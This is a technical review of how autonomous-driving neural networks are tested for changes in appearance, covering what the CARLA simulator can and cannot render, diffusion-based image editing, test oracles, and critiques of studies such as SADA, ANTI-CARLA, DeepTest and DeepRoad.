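# Testing driving networks on changes of appearance that the CARLA simulator cannot easily produce

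## What CARLA can vary, what it cannot, and how a driving network is tested

CARLA (short for "Car Learning to Act") is an open-source driving simulator. Researchers use it to train and test neural networks that steer a car or detect what is around it, because simulated crashes injure nobody and a script can recreate the same street scene as often as needed. It comes with a set of vehicles, towns and weather settings. Real roads are far more varied, so some researchers now use a generative image model to alter the images, for example by changing a car's colour or body, replacing the roadside with a different landscape, or adding snow. They then check whether the network still behaves correctly.

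Each of these is an attribute change, which alters one describable property of a scene while the rest stays the same. Keeping the rest the same is hard. For example, an image generator given the prompt "snow" may also move the edge of the road. A simulator leaves the road where it was, which is a good reason to use it wherever it can make the change itself.

### How CARLA makes an image

CARLA starts from a three-dimensional scene made of assets, which are digital models of cars, buildings and trees together with their surface textures. A physics engine moves the vehicles. A rendering engine (Unreal Engine, which also powers video games) computes how light falls on the scene and what a camera at a given spot would record. The tester can arrange all this in a script through CARLA's Python interface.

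CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* describes how a script creates and drives a car. The script picks a blueprint, a ready-made model with a list of attributes, and sets the attributes that can be changed. For example, setting the colour to "255,0,0" makes the car red. The script then places the car at a location and attaches a camera, which starts producing a stream of images. To drive the car, the script sends values for throttle, steering and brake.

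Since the engine placed every object, it also has an exact record of what each image shows. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (Cao and Ramezani, 2022) describes how to turn that record into labels without anyone having to look at the images. The procedure requests all cars and pedestrians within 120 metres, projects the corners of each object's bounding box into the camera image, and uses the depth at each corner to check whether something blocks it. An object gets a label if more than two corners are visible and it is more than 25 pixels tall.

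### What a setting changes, and what takes more work

Any claim that CARLA cannot show something needs a version number, because the software has two parallel release lines. The older line runs on Unreal Engine 4 and includes version 0.9.16, the newest entry in CARLA's list of releases as of April 2026. The newer line runs on Unreal Engine 5 and began with version 0.10.0 in December 2024.

The easiest changes to make are those that a parameter controls. CARLA has 14 numeric fields for weather: two for the sun's position, one each for cloud, rain, puddles, wetness, wind and dust, three for fog, and three for the way air scatters light. In the Unreal Engine 4 versions, cloudiness runs from 0 to 100, according to CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, so a tester can raise it in small steps and watch for the point where a network's output changes. Vehicle paint is also a parameter, but some attributes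 are locked, so the tester has to check each vehicle. Later releases added other controls. sergi-e (2020), in *CARLA 0.9.8 release*, announced a night mode, so a 2019 paper's claim that night driving is impossible in CARLA may have been right when it came out. CARLA (2020) added a switch in 0.9.11 for hiding each object in the surroundings, and CARLA (2021) made it possible in 0.9.13 to swap the textures of objects while the simulation runs.

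New shapes take more work. CARLA's *Vehicle catalogue* for the Unreal Engine 4 line has 41 entries, including 25 cars but no tractor or tram, and six models appear twice, in an older and a newer version. Users can add vehicles, but CARLA's *Content authoring* warns that detailed 3D modelling is highly complex and takes considerable skill. Users who take a model from an online repository still have to rig it (fit it with the internal skeleton that lets its parts move) and import it into Unreal Engine. This limit is common among simulators. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a language for describing driving scenes as programs, used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render its scenes and could set a car's overall colour but not its shape.

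The same goes for scenery. *CARLA 0.9.15 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2023) announced tools that generate maps and buildings procedurally, and a way to import outside assets that takes "just a few clicks". Importing is therefore less work for anyone who already has the asset. New vegetation is still added slowly, with three tree models in version 0.9.16.

Snow is one of the changes that take a lot of work to produce in CARLA. None of the 14 weather fields is for snow. A user could probably whiten the roofs and roads by swapping textures, but drifts, wheel ruts and falling flakes would need new assets or new engine code. Cao and Ramezani name snow among the conditions they can simulate in CARLA, but they list the sun, cloud cover, precipitation and puddles as what the simulator could change in 2022, and the example scenes they show are clear, cloudy or rainy.

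CARLA can make other changes but renders them imperfectly. The engine limits their realism, so better hardware or more modelling can only partly help. In *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024), MattRoweEAIF announced that the move to Unreal Engine 5 brought more realistic reflections and indirect light, and a version of Town 10 whose roads have potholes and speed bumps. Camera effects are still uneven. For example, version 0.10.0 switches off motion blur for images below 1080p because the blur produced artefacts.

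The comments in CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, part of the Unreal Engine 5 source code, describe compromises made to produce a plausible sky. The moon is two degrees wide by default, compared with about half a degree in reality, because a larger one looks better on screen. Earlier settings for indirect light flattened the shadows and differed from map to map. A network trained on such images can learn these quirks along with the appearance of the street. This is one source of the simulation-to-real gap, the difference between a network's behavior on simulated or generated input and its behavior on real input.

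Better rendering came at the price of control, at least at first:

| Attribute change | Unreal Engine 4 line, up to 0.9.16 | Unreal Engine 5 line, release 0.10.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, cloud, rain, fog | numeric settings | none: permanent daylight |
| Hiding layers of a map | possible since 0.9.11 | no support |
| New texture on an object | possible since 0.9.13 | only for objects with a blueprint |
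| Choice of vehicles | 41 | 11 remodelled ones and a mining truck |
| Importing new assets | possible | no support |

These limits are already changing. CARLA's *Vehicle catalogue* for the Unreal Engine 5 line has since grown to 17 entries. The identifiers of five cars contain "ue4", which suggests that the project carried them over from the older line. CARLA's *Weather.h*, source code with a 2026 copyright notice, contains a function that passes the weather settings on to the sky. According to the comment beside it, the sun and fog would otherwise not respond to the tester's settings.

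*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced an integration of Cosmos Transfer1, a generative model from NVIDIA that uses a text prompt to turn a CARLA sequence into variants with different architecture, vehicles, weather or light. In one sense, CARLA can now produce snow, but a neural network adds it by repainting the finished images, and the announcement includes no figures on how faithfully the network preserves everything else. "Cannot easily produce" is therefore best read as describing how much work a change takes and what the engine can guarantee about the result.

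### Which gaps matter

A condition missing from the simulator is a problem only if the car is meant to drive in it. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which its makers intend it to work. A shuttle that does not run in snow needs no snow tests. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety rules such as UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, require extensive coverage of the ODD, while a simulator offers only the conditions its developers built in.

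Baresi and colleagues test only conditions that change the images the driving network receives. Snow also changes how the tyres grip, but repainting the images can't reproduce this because the physics engine still simulates a dry road.

### How a diffusion model makes and edits an image

Most of the newer experiments use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. In training, the developers take an ordinary picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

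$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the picture is almost intact after the early steps and almost pure noise after the last ones. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it. The network also takes a text prompt as input, which steers each step towards pictures that match the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

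This procedure never uses a model of a street. If a car appears in the result, this is because pixels of that kind tend to go with that prompt, and there is no record of how far away the car is.

For testing, the more useful variants start from an existing picture, the seed image. In one variant, the model InstructPix2Pix edits the seed according to a command such as "change season to autumn", and two numbers set how strongly the image and the command each count. Baresi and colleagues show that the road loses its shape when the text has too much weight, and that the season hardly changes when the image has too much.

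Inpainting repaints only a chosen region of an image. Baresi and colleagues use a mask from the simulator that marks exactly which pixels are road. The model keeps those pixels and generates everything around them to match the prompt. This preserves the road, which a lane-keeping network needs most, but a prompt for snow then produces white verges beside a bare road that still has the simulator's original lighting.

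They therefore also try a refinement step. They add a moderate amount of noise to the inpainted picture (an intermediate $t$ in the formula above), and a diffusion model then removes the noise from the whole image, including the road. They also give the model a map of the edges in the original picture to help keep the road in place. Adding more noise blends the parts better but increases the risk of changing the road.

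### The network under test

The network under test is a trained network whose weights stay fixed while the tester checks its behaviour. In the central case here, it is a convolutional controller. It is convolutional because it passes small learned filters over the camera image, layer after layer, until a few numbers remain, and it is a controller because those numbers are driving commands. For example, given an image of a straight lane with a red car close ahead, it outputs a steering value near zero to keep straight and an acceleration value below zero to slow down. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) studies networks of this type in CARLA, with steering, throttle and brake as outputs.

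Unlike a controller, a perception model outputs a description of what is in the image. SqueezeDet, the car detector that Fremont and colleagues tested, draws boxes around the cars it finds. A segmentation network assigns a label, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to each pixel. Their mistakes have a place in the image, so a tester can point to the car that the detector missed. A controller also has to find the car, but it does so implicitly, and its output doesn't include the detection. When it accelerates towards the red car, its output alone doesn't show whether it missed the car or misjudged the distance. It can also brake for a bad reason, such as a shadow, and still appear to drive correctly.

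Changes of appearance make interesting tests for a controller because the colour of the car ahead and the buildings behind it should have almost no influence on the steering. SeFaR, one of two University of Virginia methods for testing such a controller, changes exactly these two things.

### An image without a correct answer

A test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the network's output on a test image is acceptable. For a rendered image, the engine's record supplies most of the oracle. A generated image comes with neither a correct steering value nor a list of objects from which to work one out. This is called the test oracle problem, and testers have two main ways to work around it.

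One is to compare. If $f$ is the controller, $x$ the seed image and $x'$ the version with the changed attribute, the tester demands that

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

for some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Repainting a car from red to blue should leave the steering about where it was. The rule is cheap and needs no labels, but it measures consistency. A controller that overlooks the red car and then overlooks the blue one passes. Somebody also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the number of failures depends on that choice. And the rule doesn't suit every attribute, since a careful driver does slow down in thick fog.

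The other way is to write a requirement with a precondition on the scene and a postcondition on the output. For example, if a car is within ten metres ahead in the same lane, the controller must not accelerate. This can catch the controller that overlooks both cars. But the tester has to know that the car in the generated picture really is within ten metres, and the generator does not measure that distance.

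Both oracles are reliable only for valid tests, meaning generated images that still meet the oracle's conditions. In an invalid test described by Baresi and colleagues, the road runs straight in the seed image but bends left in the generated one. A controller that steers left on the generated image has driven correctly, but the comparison rule would report a failure. Testers therefore have to rule out such generator errors before they count the network's failures.

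### One image or a whole drive

In open-loop testing, the tester shows the network separate images and judges each output by itself. In closed-loop testing, the outputs drive the car and so determine the next image. An open-loop test can overstate or understate the effect of an error. A large steering error on a single frame may do no harm on the road, because the controller corrects it a fraction of a second later. A slight pull to the left on every frame can stay within the tolerance each time and still take the car out of its lane, where the camera captures a view that is not in the test set.

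Boloor and colleagues point out that earlier work on deceiving driving networks mostly counted wrong predictions on still images or a fixed set of views. They instead consider the steering over all the frames in which the altered stretch of road is visible, and count lane violations and crashes.

Closed-loop tests are slow. In one set of experiments, each drive took 20 to 40 seconds of simulation. Adding a diffusion model makes a drive take much longer, because Baresi and colleagues note that these models need seconds to produce one image, while a simulator produces several images per second. Consecutive frames can also differ drastically, with a house in one frame becoming a hedge in the next. A failure in such a drive would reveal little about how the network drives when its surroundings stay consistent. Both problems favour open-loop tests, but closed-loop tests remain possible. Baresi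 and colleagues used the diffusion models' images to train a smaller network that repaints frames faster and more consistently, and with that network in the loop their simulations took only about 2% longer.

### Ordinary changes and attacks

Researchers had long known that small changes to an image can mislead a neural network. Most of the well-known cases are adversarial examples, which Boloor and colleagues define as deliberately calculated perturbations that cause a wrong output. Their attack places black lines on the road and uses an optimisation procedure to search for the position and angle that push the car furthest off course.

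Testers choose natural attribute changes, such as a blue car or low sun, because they occur in ordinary traffic. If the network fails under one of them, the same failure could happen on the road without an attacker, and the tester can begin to ask how often it would. After a successful attack, the tester first has to ask whether anyone would paint those lines.

Adversarial attacks and tests of ordinary changes in appearance overlap. A generated image differs from its seed image in many pixels unrelated to the attribute being changed, and some of these accidental differences might mislead the network as a calculated perturbation does. An attacker's search procedure also works just as well on ordinary conditions. It can vary the sun's height and the fog's density, instead of the angle of a painted line, to look for the weather in which the controller drives worst.

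## Searching the conditions CARLA does offer: SADA and ANTI-CARLA

To search for the conditions in which a controller drives worst, a tester must first list what may vary, give each item a range, and decide how to score a drive. A search procedure can then pick settings and run the simulation. Better procedures use the scores so far to choose the next settings.

### Scenic: describing a range of scenes

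A tester can write such a list in Scenic, the scene-description language of Fremont and colleagues. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes. For example, the line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a second car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, and each run draws a new position within those ranges. The tester can add requirements, and the software discards any scene that breaks one.

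Fremont and colleagues used Scenic in CARLA to test a driver that plans and steers but has no perception component. It had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light. They varied the junction, the other car's speed, and the distance between the two cars when the driver's light turned green. The cars had to stay more than 5 metres apart, and the driver broke this rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 runs on another. The distance between the cars when the light changed mattered most.

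### SADA: learning where a driver fails

A list of failed runs doesn't show how far each failure extends. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, tried to learn the whole distribution of settings that defeat a driver. If $\mu$ is a vector of settings, $E_\mu$ the simulated environment they produce and $Q$ the score of driver $A$ in it, they count a failure when

$$Q(A,E_\mu)\le\epsilon$$

The driver was a controller, designed in 2018, that had learned by imitation in CARLA to convert a camera image and an instruction such as "turn right at the next intersection" into driving commands. Because the experiments were slow, Hamdi and colleagues varied only three settings: the height of the camera, its pitch (how far it tilts up or down) and the weather preset. The tasks were to drive straight, to make one turn, and to navigate between two random points. The score was the share of five trips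 that the driver completed. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.6, a driver that completed three of the five trips counted as failing.

They first scored the driver under 1,000 random settings, which takes about 250 hours of simulation at their figure of 15 minutes per setting. They then used the 100 worst settings to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one generates examples and the other learns to distinguish them from the training examples. Each example is a set of three numbers, so the GAN doesn't generate images. In an optional step called boosting, they scored some of the GAN's generated settings, added them to the pool of scored settings and trained a new GAN on the worst of the enlarged pool.

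Finally, they drew new settings from the GAN and from several simpler methods (100 per method according to the main text, 50 according to the appendix) and counted how often the driver failed. The table gives these failure rates, with the spread of the settings in brackets. Spread is the average standard deviation per parameter, with each parameter on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Source of the settings | Straight | One turn | Navigation |
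|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 8% (0.194) | 18% (0.623) | 48% (0.572) |
| One Gaussian fitted to the worst 100 | 54% (0.087) | 30% (0.528) | 64% (0.439) |
| Mixture of 50 Gaussians | 92% (0.122) | 68% (0.556) | 100% (0.559) |
| Support vector machine | 96% (0.089) | 100% (0.311) | 100% (0.517) |
| Gaussian process regression | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.268) | 100% (0.700) |
| GAN | 100% (0.048) | 98% (0.104) | 98% (0.137) |
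| GAN with boosting | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.001) | 100% (0.058) |

All the learned methods beat random sampling, but the GAN has no clear advantage here. Gaussian process regression, a standard way to predict the score from the settings, also reached 100% on every task, and its failures were much more varied on the two harder tasks. The boosted GAN's spread of 0.001 on the turning task means that it proposed practically the same setting every time, which is a poor result for a method meant to describe the whole distribution of failures. The GAN did better relative to the other methods when there were more parameters, for example on an object detector with eight.

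The driver was very sensitive to small changes in the camera's height and pitch, and weather affected it least. Hamdi and colleagues suggest that this is because the driver had trained in several kinds of weather but always with the same camera position. The result is reassuring about CARLA's weather presets, but it doesn't show how the driver would perform in weather that CARLA doesn't have.

Their experiments on the object detector, which used the 3D software Blender, show that a failure can also depend on how detailed the model of the object is. Camera and light positions that the GAN learned on a simple car model made the detector fail 96.4% of the time on that model. On a more detailed car, the same positions never made it fail, while random positions did so 26% of the time. The search on the simple model had apparently found a weakness in how the detector handled that model. Positions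 learned on the detailed car also worked on the simple one, where they made the detector fail 90.4% of the time.

### ANTI-CARLA: a search that accepts any driver

Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, built a reusable framework for such searches. The tester fills in three files. The scene file names the town and the track, gives a range for each condition (0 to 100 for cloudiness, for example) and limits how fast a condition may change. The agent file lists the controller and its sensors, and the sampler file names the method that will choose the settings. Each drive then receives a test score

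$$TS=\sum_k w_k I_k$$

where $I_k$ stands for infractions of type $k$, such as collisions or running a red light, and $w_k$ is the weight that the CARLA driving challenge gives to that type. A high score means bad driving.

The framework offers three sampling methods that ignore earlier results (random, grid and Halton) and two that use them. The experiments compare only random sampling and random neighbourhood search, which is one of the two that use earlier results. It begins with random settings, and when a drive gets a high test score, it tries settings close to the ones used in that drive.

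Ramakrishna and colleagues mainly tested a controller called Learning by Cheating (LBC). Its developers first trained a "teacher" with full access to the simulator's internal information, then trained a camera-based controller to imitate it. LBC had scored 100% on the original CARLA benchmark. For each sampler, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran LBC on 100 scenes in each of two towns. The scenes lasted 30 to 60 seconds and varied in cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. Any collision, infraction or unfinished route counted as a failure.

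LBC failed 13 scenes in Town 5 and 17 in Town 3 with random sampling, compared with 21 and 27 with neighbourhood search. Neighbourhood search found about 60% more failures in the same number of scenes, but it took longer, so the gain per hour of computing was only about 30%. Because it searches near earlier failures, many of the extra failures may come from weaknesses already found.

Ramakrishna and colleagues find this clustering useful because it makes common causes easier to spot, and they point to heavy rain and dusk. This is plausible, but four conditions varied at once, and the road varied too. In Town 3 the failures occurred around a tunnel and near traffic lights and signs, and in one example LBC runs a red light with no rain and little traffic. Showing that rain caused a failure would require repeating the same scene without the rain.

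They also ran TransFuser, which combines camera images with laser distance measurements, on the 100 random scenes from Town 5. It failed 23, compared with 13 for LBC. The main reason was timeouts, which occur when a car can't recover from a collision or when the controller brakes hard and stops unexpectedly. Apart from timeouts, TransFuser had far fewer collisions and infractions than LBC. It looks worse only because counting failed scenes treats an unnecessary stop the same as a crash.

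### A stunt controller and the limits of grip

In SADA, the weather setting changed only the camera images. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) also used weather to set the road's friction. They tested a controller that performs a J-turn, in which the car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. For each manoeuvre, the controller schedules five phases with fixed commands and sets the conditions for switching from one phase to the next. Its reported success rate was 90.11%, measured on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

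Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran all 1,152 combinations of four kinds of weather, day or night, four waiting times before the start, three follow-on times, and four reverse speeds and three headings at which the controller switches phase. They accepted a trial only if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding when the manoeuvre ended. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both conditions in 195 (16.9%).

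The starting state had the strongest effect. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, every trial failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Longer waits gave acceptance rates of 17.0% to 27.1%. The switching points also had a large effect, and six of the twelve combinations of speed and heading produced no accepted trial. The acceptance rate in fog was only 4.9%, but the fog trials also started with the car rolling, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. In rain, with friction reduced from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate was 22.6%, slightly higher than the 20.1% in clear weather.

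The 16.9% is therefore an average over a grid that includes switching points the training was never meant to cover, not the chance that this controller will succeed on a road. In the best combination of speed and heading, 54 of the 96 trials passed. Excluding the trials with half-second waits, 54 of 72 passed, or 75%. Success under the training conditions was a poor guide to success elsewhere, but the results don't show that slippery roads were the cause.

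Friction still needs a physics simulator because it limits the forces on the tyre:

$$\sqrt{F_x^2+F_y^2}\le\mu F_z$$

Here $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ the sideways force, $F_z$ the load on the tyre and $\mu$ the friction coefficient (not SADA's vector of settings). When $\mu$ falls, the tyre has less force available for braking and steering combined. Repainting an image changes neither $\mu$ nor the state of the suspension. A camera can record the same frame from a car standing still as from one rolling at half a metre per second.

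CARLA's physics also needs checking. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, which turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the average of 181.6 in the accepted simulations. However, the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, while its roll was only about a tenth as large. The real car was slower, but that can't explain both differences, because a real car rolls more when its sideways acceleration is higher. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

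### Exact labels, imperfect repeats

CARLA's strongest advantage over generated images is its exact record of where everything is. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, used this record to test whether learned drivers stop when they should. In one scenario, two parked cars leave a gap that ranges from 3.64 metres to nothing across layouts. The software measures each layout with a tolerance of 5 millimetres and labels it passable or blocked, so the right decision is known before each run. One learned driver, TFv6, stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap, and another, BridgeDrive, hit the cars in all 12. CARLA's usual driving score can hide this difference. With the gap fully closed and the same traffic seed (the number that starts the random traffic), BridgeDrive pushed past the cars and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1.

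Another of their scenarios swaps fourteen roadside objects, each sticking out half a metre into the lane. This is an attribute change in the strict sense, and the tester can verify that the geometry stayed the same.

Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed traffic seed does not reproduce the same drive, so they treat each run as a random draw and report intervals. LBC might therefore succeed on a second attempt at a scene it failed once in ANTI-CARLA.

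### What a search cannot reach

SADA searches a box, $[\mu_{\min},\mu_{\max}]^d$, with one dimension for each of $d$ parameters. It can find the worst point inside the box but nothing outside it, so it can't produce snow or the shape of a tractor if no parameter controls them. Scenic has the same limit, since it can vary any parameter the simulator exposes but no others.

Searches often cover a smaller range of conditions than the simulator allows. ANTI-CARLA's specification file lets the time of day run from −90 to 90 degrees, but the experiments started at 0, which is dusk, and so left out the night. Each added parameter also multiplies the number of combinations, so even a careful search can miss things within the range it covers. Chandra Shekar and colleagues checked this by replaying an adaptive search on their complete grid. The search used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the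 195 accepted ones, but it missed two small regions where the controller occasionally succeeded. A search for failures could miss a small region in the same way.

Newer tools make searching easier but expand the range of conditions only slightly. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) packages nine pretrained drivers so that testers can run them in any CARLA scene. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) combines 12 driving systems with five search methods, and the number of scenes it could run in a given time grew almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators. Its search can change the vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, routes, town, traffic lights and weather, but the weather settings are still CARLA's own.

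A tester can widen the range of conditions by modelling a new asset, which the search can then use like any other, with exact labels. Simulators that render scenes with neural networks could add more realistic images. However, Bulat and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for the many repeated runs their method needs, and nobody has yet found a way to certify the geometry of such scenes.

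## Adding rain and snow to recorded drives: DeepTest and DeepRoad

A tester can also work without the simulator by adding rain or snow to recordings of real drives. These recordings often include the human driver's steering angle at each moment. If the tester changes nothing else in the frames, the road stays in the same place, so that angle should still be roughly right.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used image filters to draw rain and fog over frames from recorded drives. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to repaint sunny frames as snowy or rainy ones. Both tested networks from a contest held by Udacity, an online education company that had published recorded drives and asked entrants to predict the steering angle from the camera images.

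### The metamorphic relation

The comparison rule behind these tests comes from metamorphic testing, which software testers have used since the 1990s for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. They check a rule, called a metamorphic relation, that links the outputs of two runs. For example, a program that computes sines should satisfy $\sin(-x)=-\sin(x)$, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either.

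The simplest relation requires a driving network $f$ to give the same output when a transformation $\tau$ changes only the weather in an image $x$, so $f(\tau(x))=f(x)$. Zhang and colleagues call this "too strong to be practical", because a slightly different steering angle may be just as safe. They therefore allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$, which gives the comparison rule described earlier, $|f(x')-f(x)|\le\varepsilon$, with $x'=\tau(x)$.

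Suppose a network steers 3 degrees to the left on a sunny frame and 15 degrees to the left on the snowy version. The difference is 12 degrees, so the network fails with a bound of 10 degrees and passes with a bound of 20.

### DeepTest: filters on real footage

DeepTest tested three networks that had come second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest. Rambo merges three convolutional networks and works from the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one that uses the previous 100 frames. Epoch is a single convolutional network, which Tian and colleagues trained themselves because no trained version was public.

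DeepTest uses nine transformations. Two change the brightness and contrast of the whole image. Four shift, scale, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera angle. The other three add blur, fog and rain, the last two built from Photoshop effects.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide the search. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. A neuron counts as activated when its scaled output exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in their experiments. The idea comes from software testing, where testers try to run every line of code at least once. The search applies two transformations to a seed image. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image had activated, the search keeps it and tries the same transformations again. For Chauffeur's convolutional part, 254 images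 found this way reached 88% coverage, compared with 75% for 7,000 images made with single transformations.

High coverage is useful only if it leads to failures that testers would otherwise miss, and later work casts doubt on whether it does. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared coverage-guided search with attacks that use the network's gradients to calculate harmful pixel changes. The coverage-guided search found fewer failures on the nine image classifiers tested. Retraining on images that raised coverage worked no better than retraining on images that did not.

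The part of DeepTest that lasted is its oracle. Tian and colleagues compared the network's angle on the altered image, $\theta_{ti}$, with the human driver's angle, $\hat\theta_i$:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. The tolerance grows with this error, so the least accurate network is allowed the largest deviation. With $\lambda=5$, Epoch, whose mean squared error was 0.10, can differ from the human angle by up to $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ without breaking the rule. If the error is on the same scale as the networks' outputs, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, this limit would be almost 18 degrees. For Rambo, whose error was 0.05, it would be 12.5 degrees.

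With $\lambda=5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous outputs. Of these, 4,112 came from Rambo in fog and only 27 from Rambo in rain. Chauffeur showed the opposite pattern, with 650 failures in rain and 201 in fog. Rambo may struggle in fog because a layer of fog washes out contrast, which shrinks the differences between frames that Rambo takes as input. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance $\lambda$. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts rain failures from 6,133 to 63, but fog failures only from 9,018 to 2,801.

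Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. They had already filtered the simpler transformations, keeping only those that left the network's average error almost unchanged. This filter removes unfair tests, such as a 30-degree rotation after which the correct steering angle is unknown, but it would also remove any transformation on which the network really fails most of the time.

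DeepTest then retrained Epoch on a mixture of its original data and images with added rain and fog. Epoch's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. DeepTest had split the frames of one drive at random into training and test images, so many test frames probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set. Both sets also used the same artificial rain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the retrained network would handle real rain on another road.

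### DeepRoad: learning snow from video

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather effects look unrealistic. Its fog looks like smoke mixed into a darkened picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Its rain is lines drawn over the frame, without the wet, blurred windscreen of a real rainy drive. When a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the network or the unrealistic picture. Simple filters cannot produce snow, because it changes the road and the trees in different ways.

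DeepRoad uses UNIT, an image-translation method that learns from unpaired images. It needs sunny frames and snowy frames, but they don't have to show the same streets. One encoder compresses sunny frames into lists of numbers, and another does the same for snowy frames. One generator turns these lists into sunny pictures, and another turns them into snowy pictures. To add snow to a sunny frame, UNIT passes the frame through the sunny encoder and the resulting list through the snowy generator.

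Training has three goals. Each encoder and its generator must reproduce their own kind of picture. As in any GAN, a second network must be unable to tell the generated snow scenes from real ones. A frame translated from sun to snow and back must match the original. The third goal makes UNIT less likely to move the road, but the training doesn't measure where the road is. In the conference version of the study, Zhang and colleagues warn that trees or cars may be missing from the generated images.

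The snowy frames came from a 29-minute YouTube video and the rainy ones from a 69-minute video, with 1,000 frames from each. The sunny frames came from two of Udacity's highway recordings. Zhang and colleagues translated the recordings and counted the frames on which each network's angle changed by more than the error bound:

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
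| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent network at every bound. In rain, its lead over Chauffeur was small at 10 degrees and much clearer at 40. But a consistent network is not necessarily accurate, because one that gave the same steering angle for every image would have zero inconsistencies.

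Autumn's results look suspicious. In rain, its count of inconsistent outputs is the same at all four bounds, so all 5,279 were off by more than 40 degrees. According to Tian and colleagues, the steering in Udacity's data only goes to 25 degrees on either side. A change of more than 40 degrees on a highway would then mean a swing from far on one side to far on the other.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Autumn may also have done badly because it computes its input from optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. UNIT translates each frame separately, so snow or rain that changes from one frame to the next could look like motion. An error in scaling the angles could also produce such figures. Repeating the test with a translator that keeps consecutive frames consistent would help distinguish these explanations.

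Zhang and colleagues also built a filter for driving systems that rejects an image if its features are too far from those of the training images. At one threshold, it rejected all the real rainy frames and 85% of the real snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. A car with such a filter could hand control to the driver in snow, so some of the failures in the table might never affect the steering. However, the rainy and snowy frames came from YouTube and the sunny ones from Udacity, so the filter may have partly recognised a different camera or road rather than the weather.

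### Should a careful driver steer the same way in snow?

Geometry partly supports the relation, because a bend needs about the same steering angle in light rain as in sunshine if the tyres grip and the car follows the same line. In heavy snow, both conditions may fail. Snow can hide the lane markings, and a careful driver may follow the tracks of the car in front or keep away from a buried verge. DeepTest's reference angle comes from a human who drove without the added snow or rain.

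The error bound has to allow for such differences. Setting it requires a judgement about correct driving, because a narrow bound counts sensible caution as an error and a wide one misses real mistakes. DeepRoad's narrowest bound, 10 degrees, is already wide. If the angle is that of the front wheels, as Tian and colleagues define it, a constant 10 degrees would take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres around a circle with a radius of 16 metres. A highway driver could never need that much extra steering because of the weather. A tester could base the bound on how much human steering differs between dry and snowy trips on the same road, but neither study did so.

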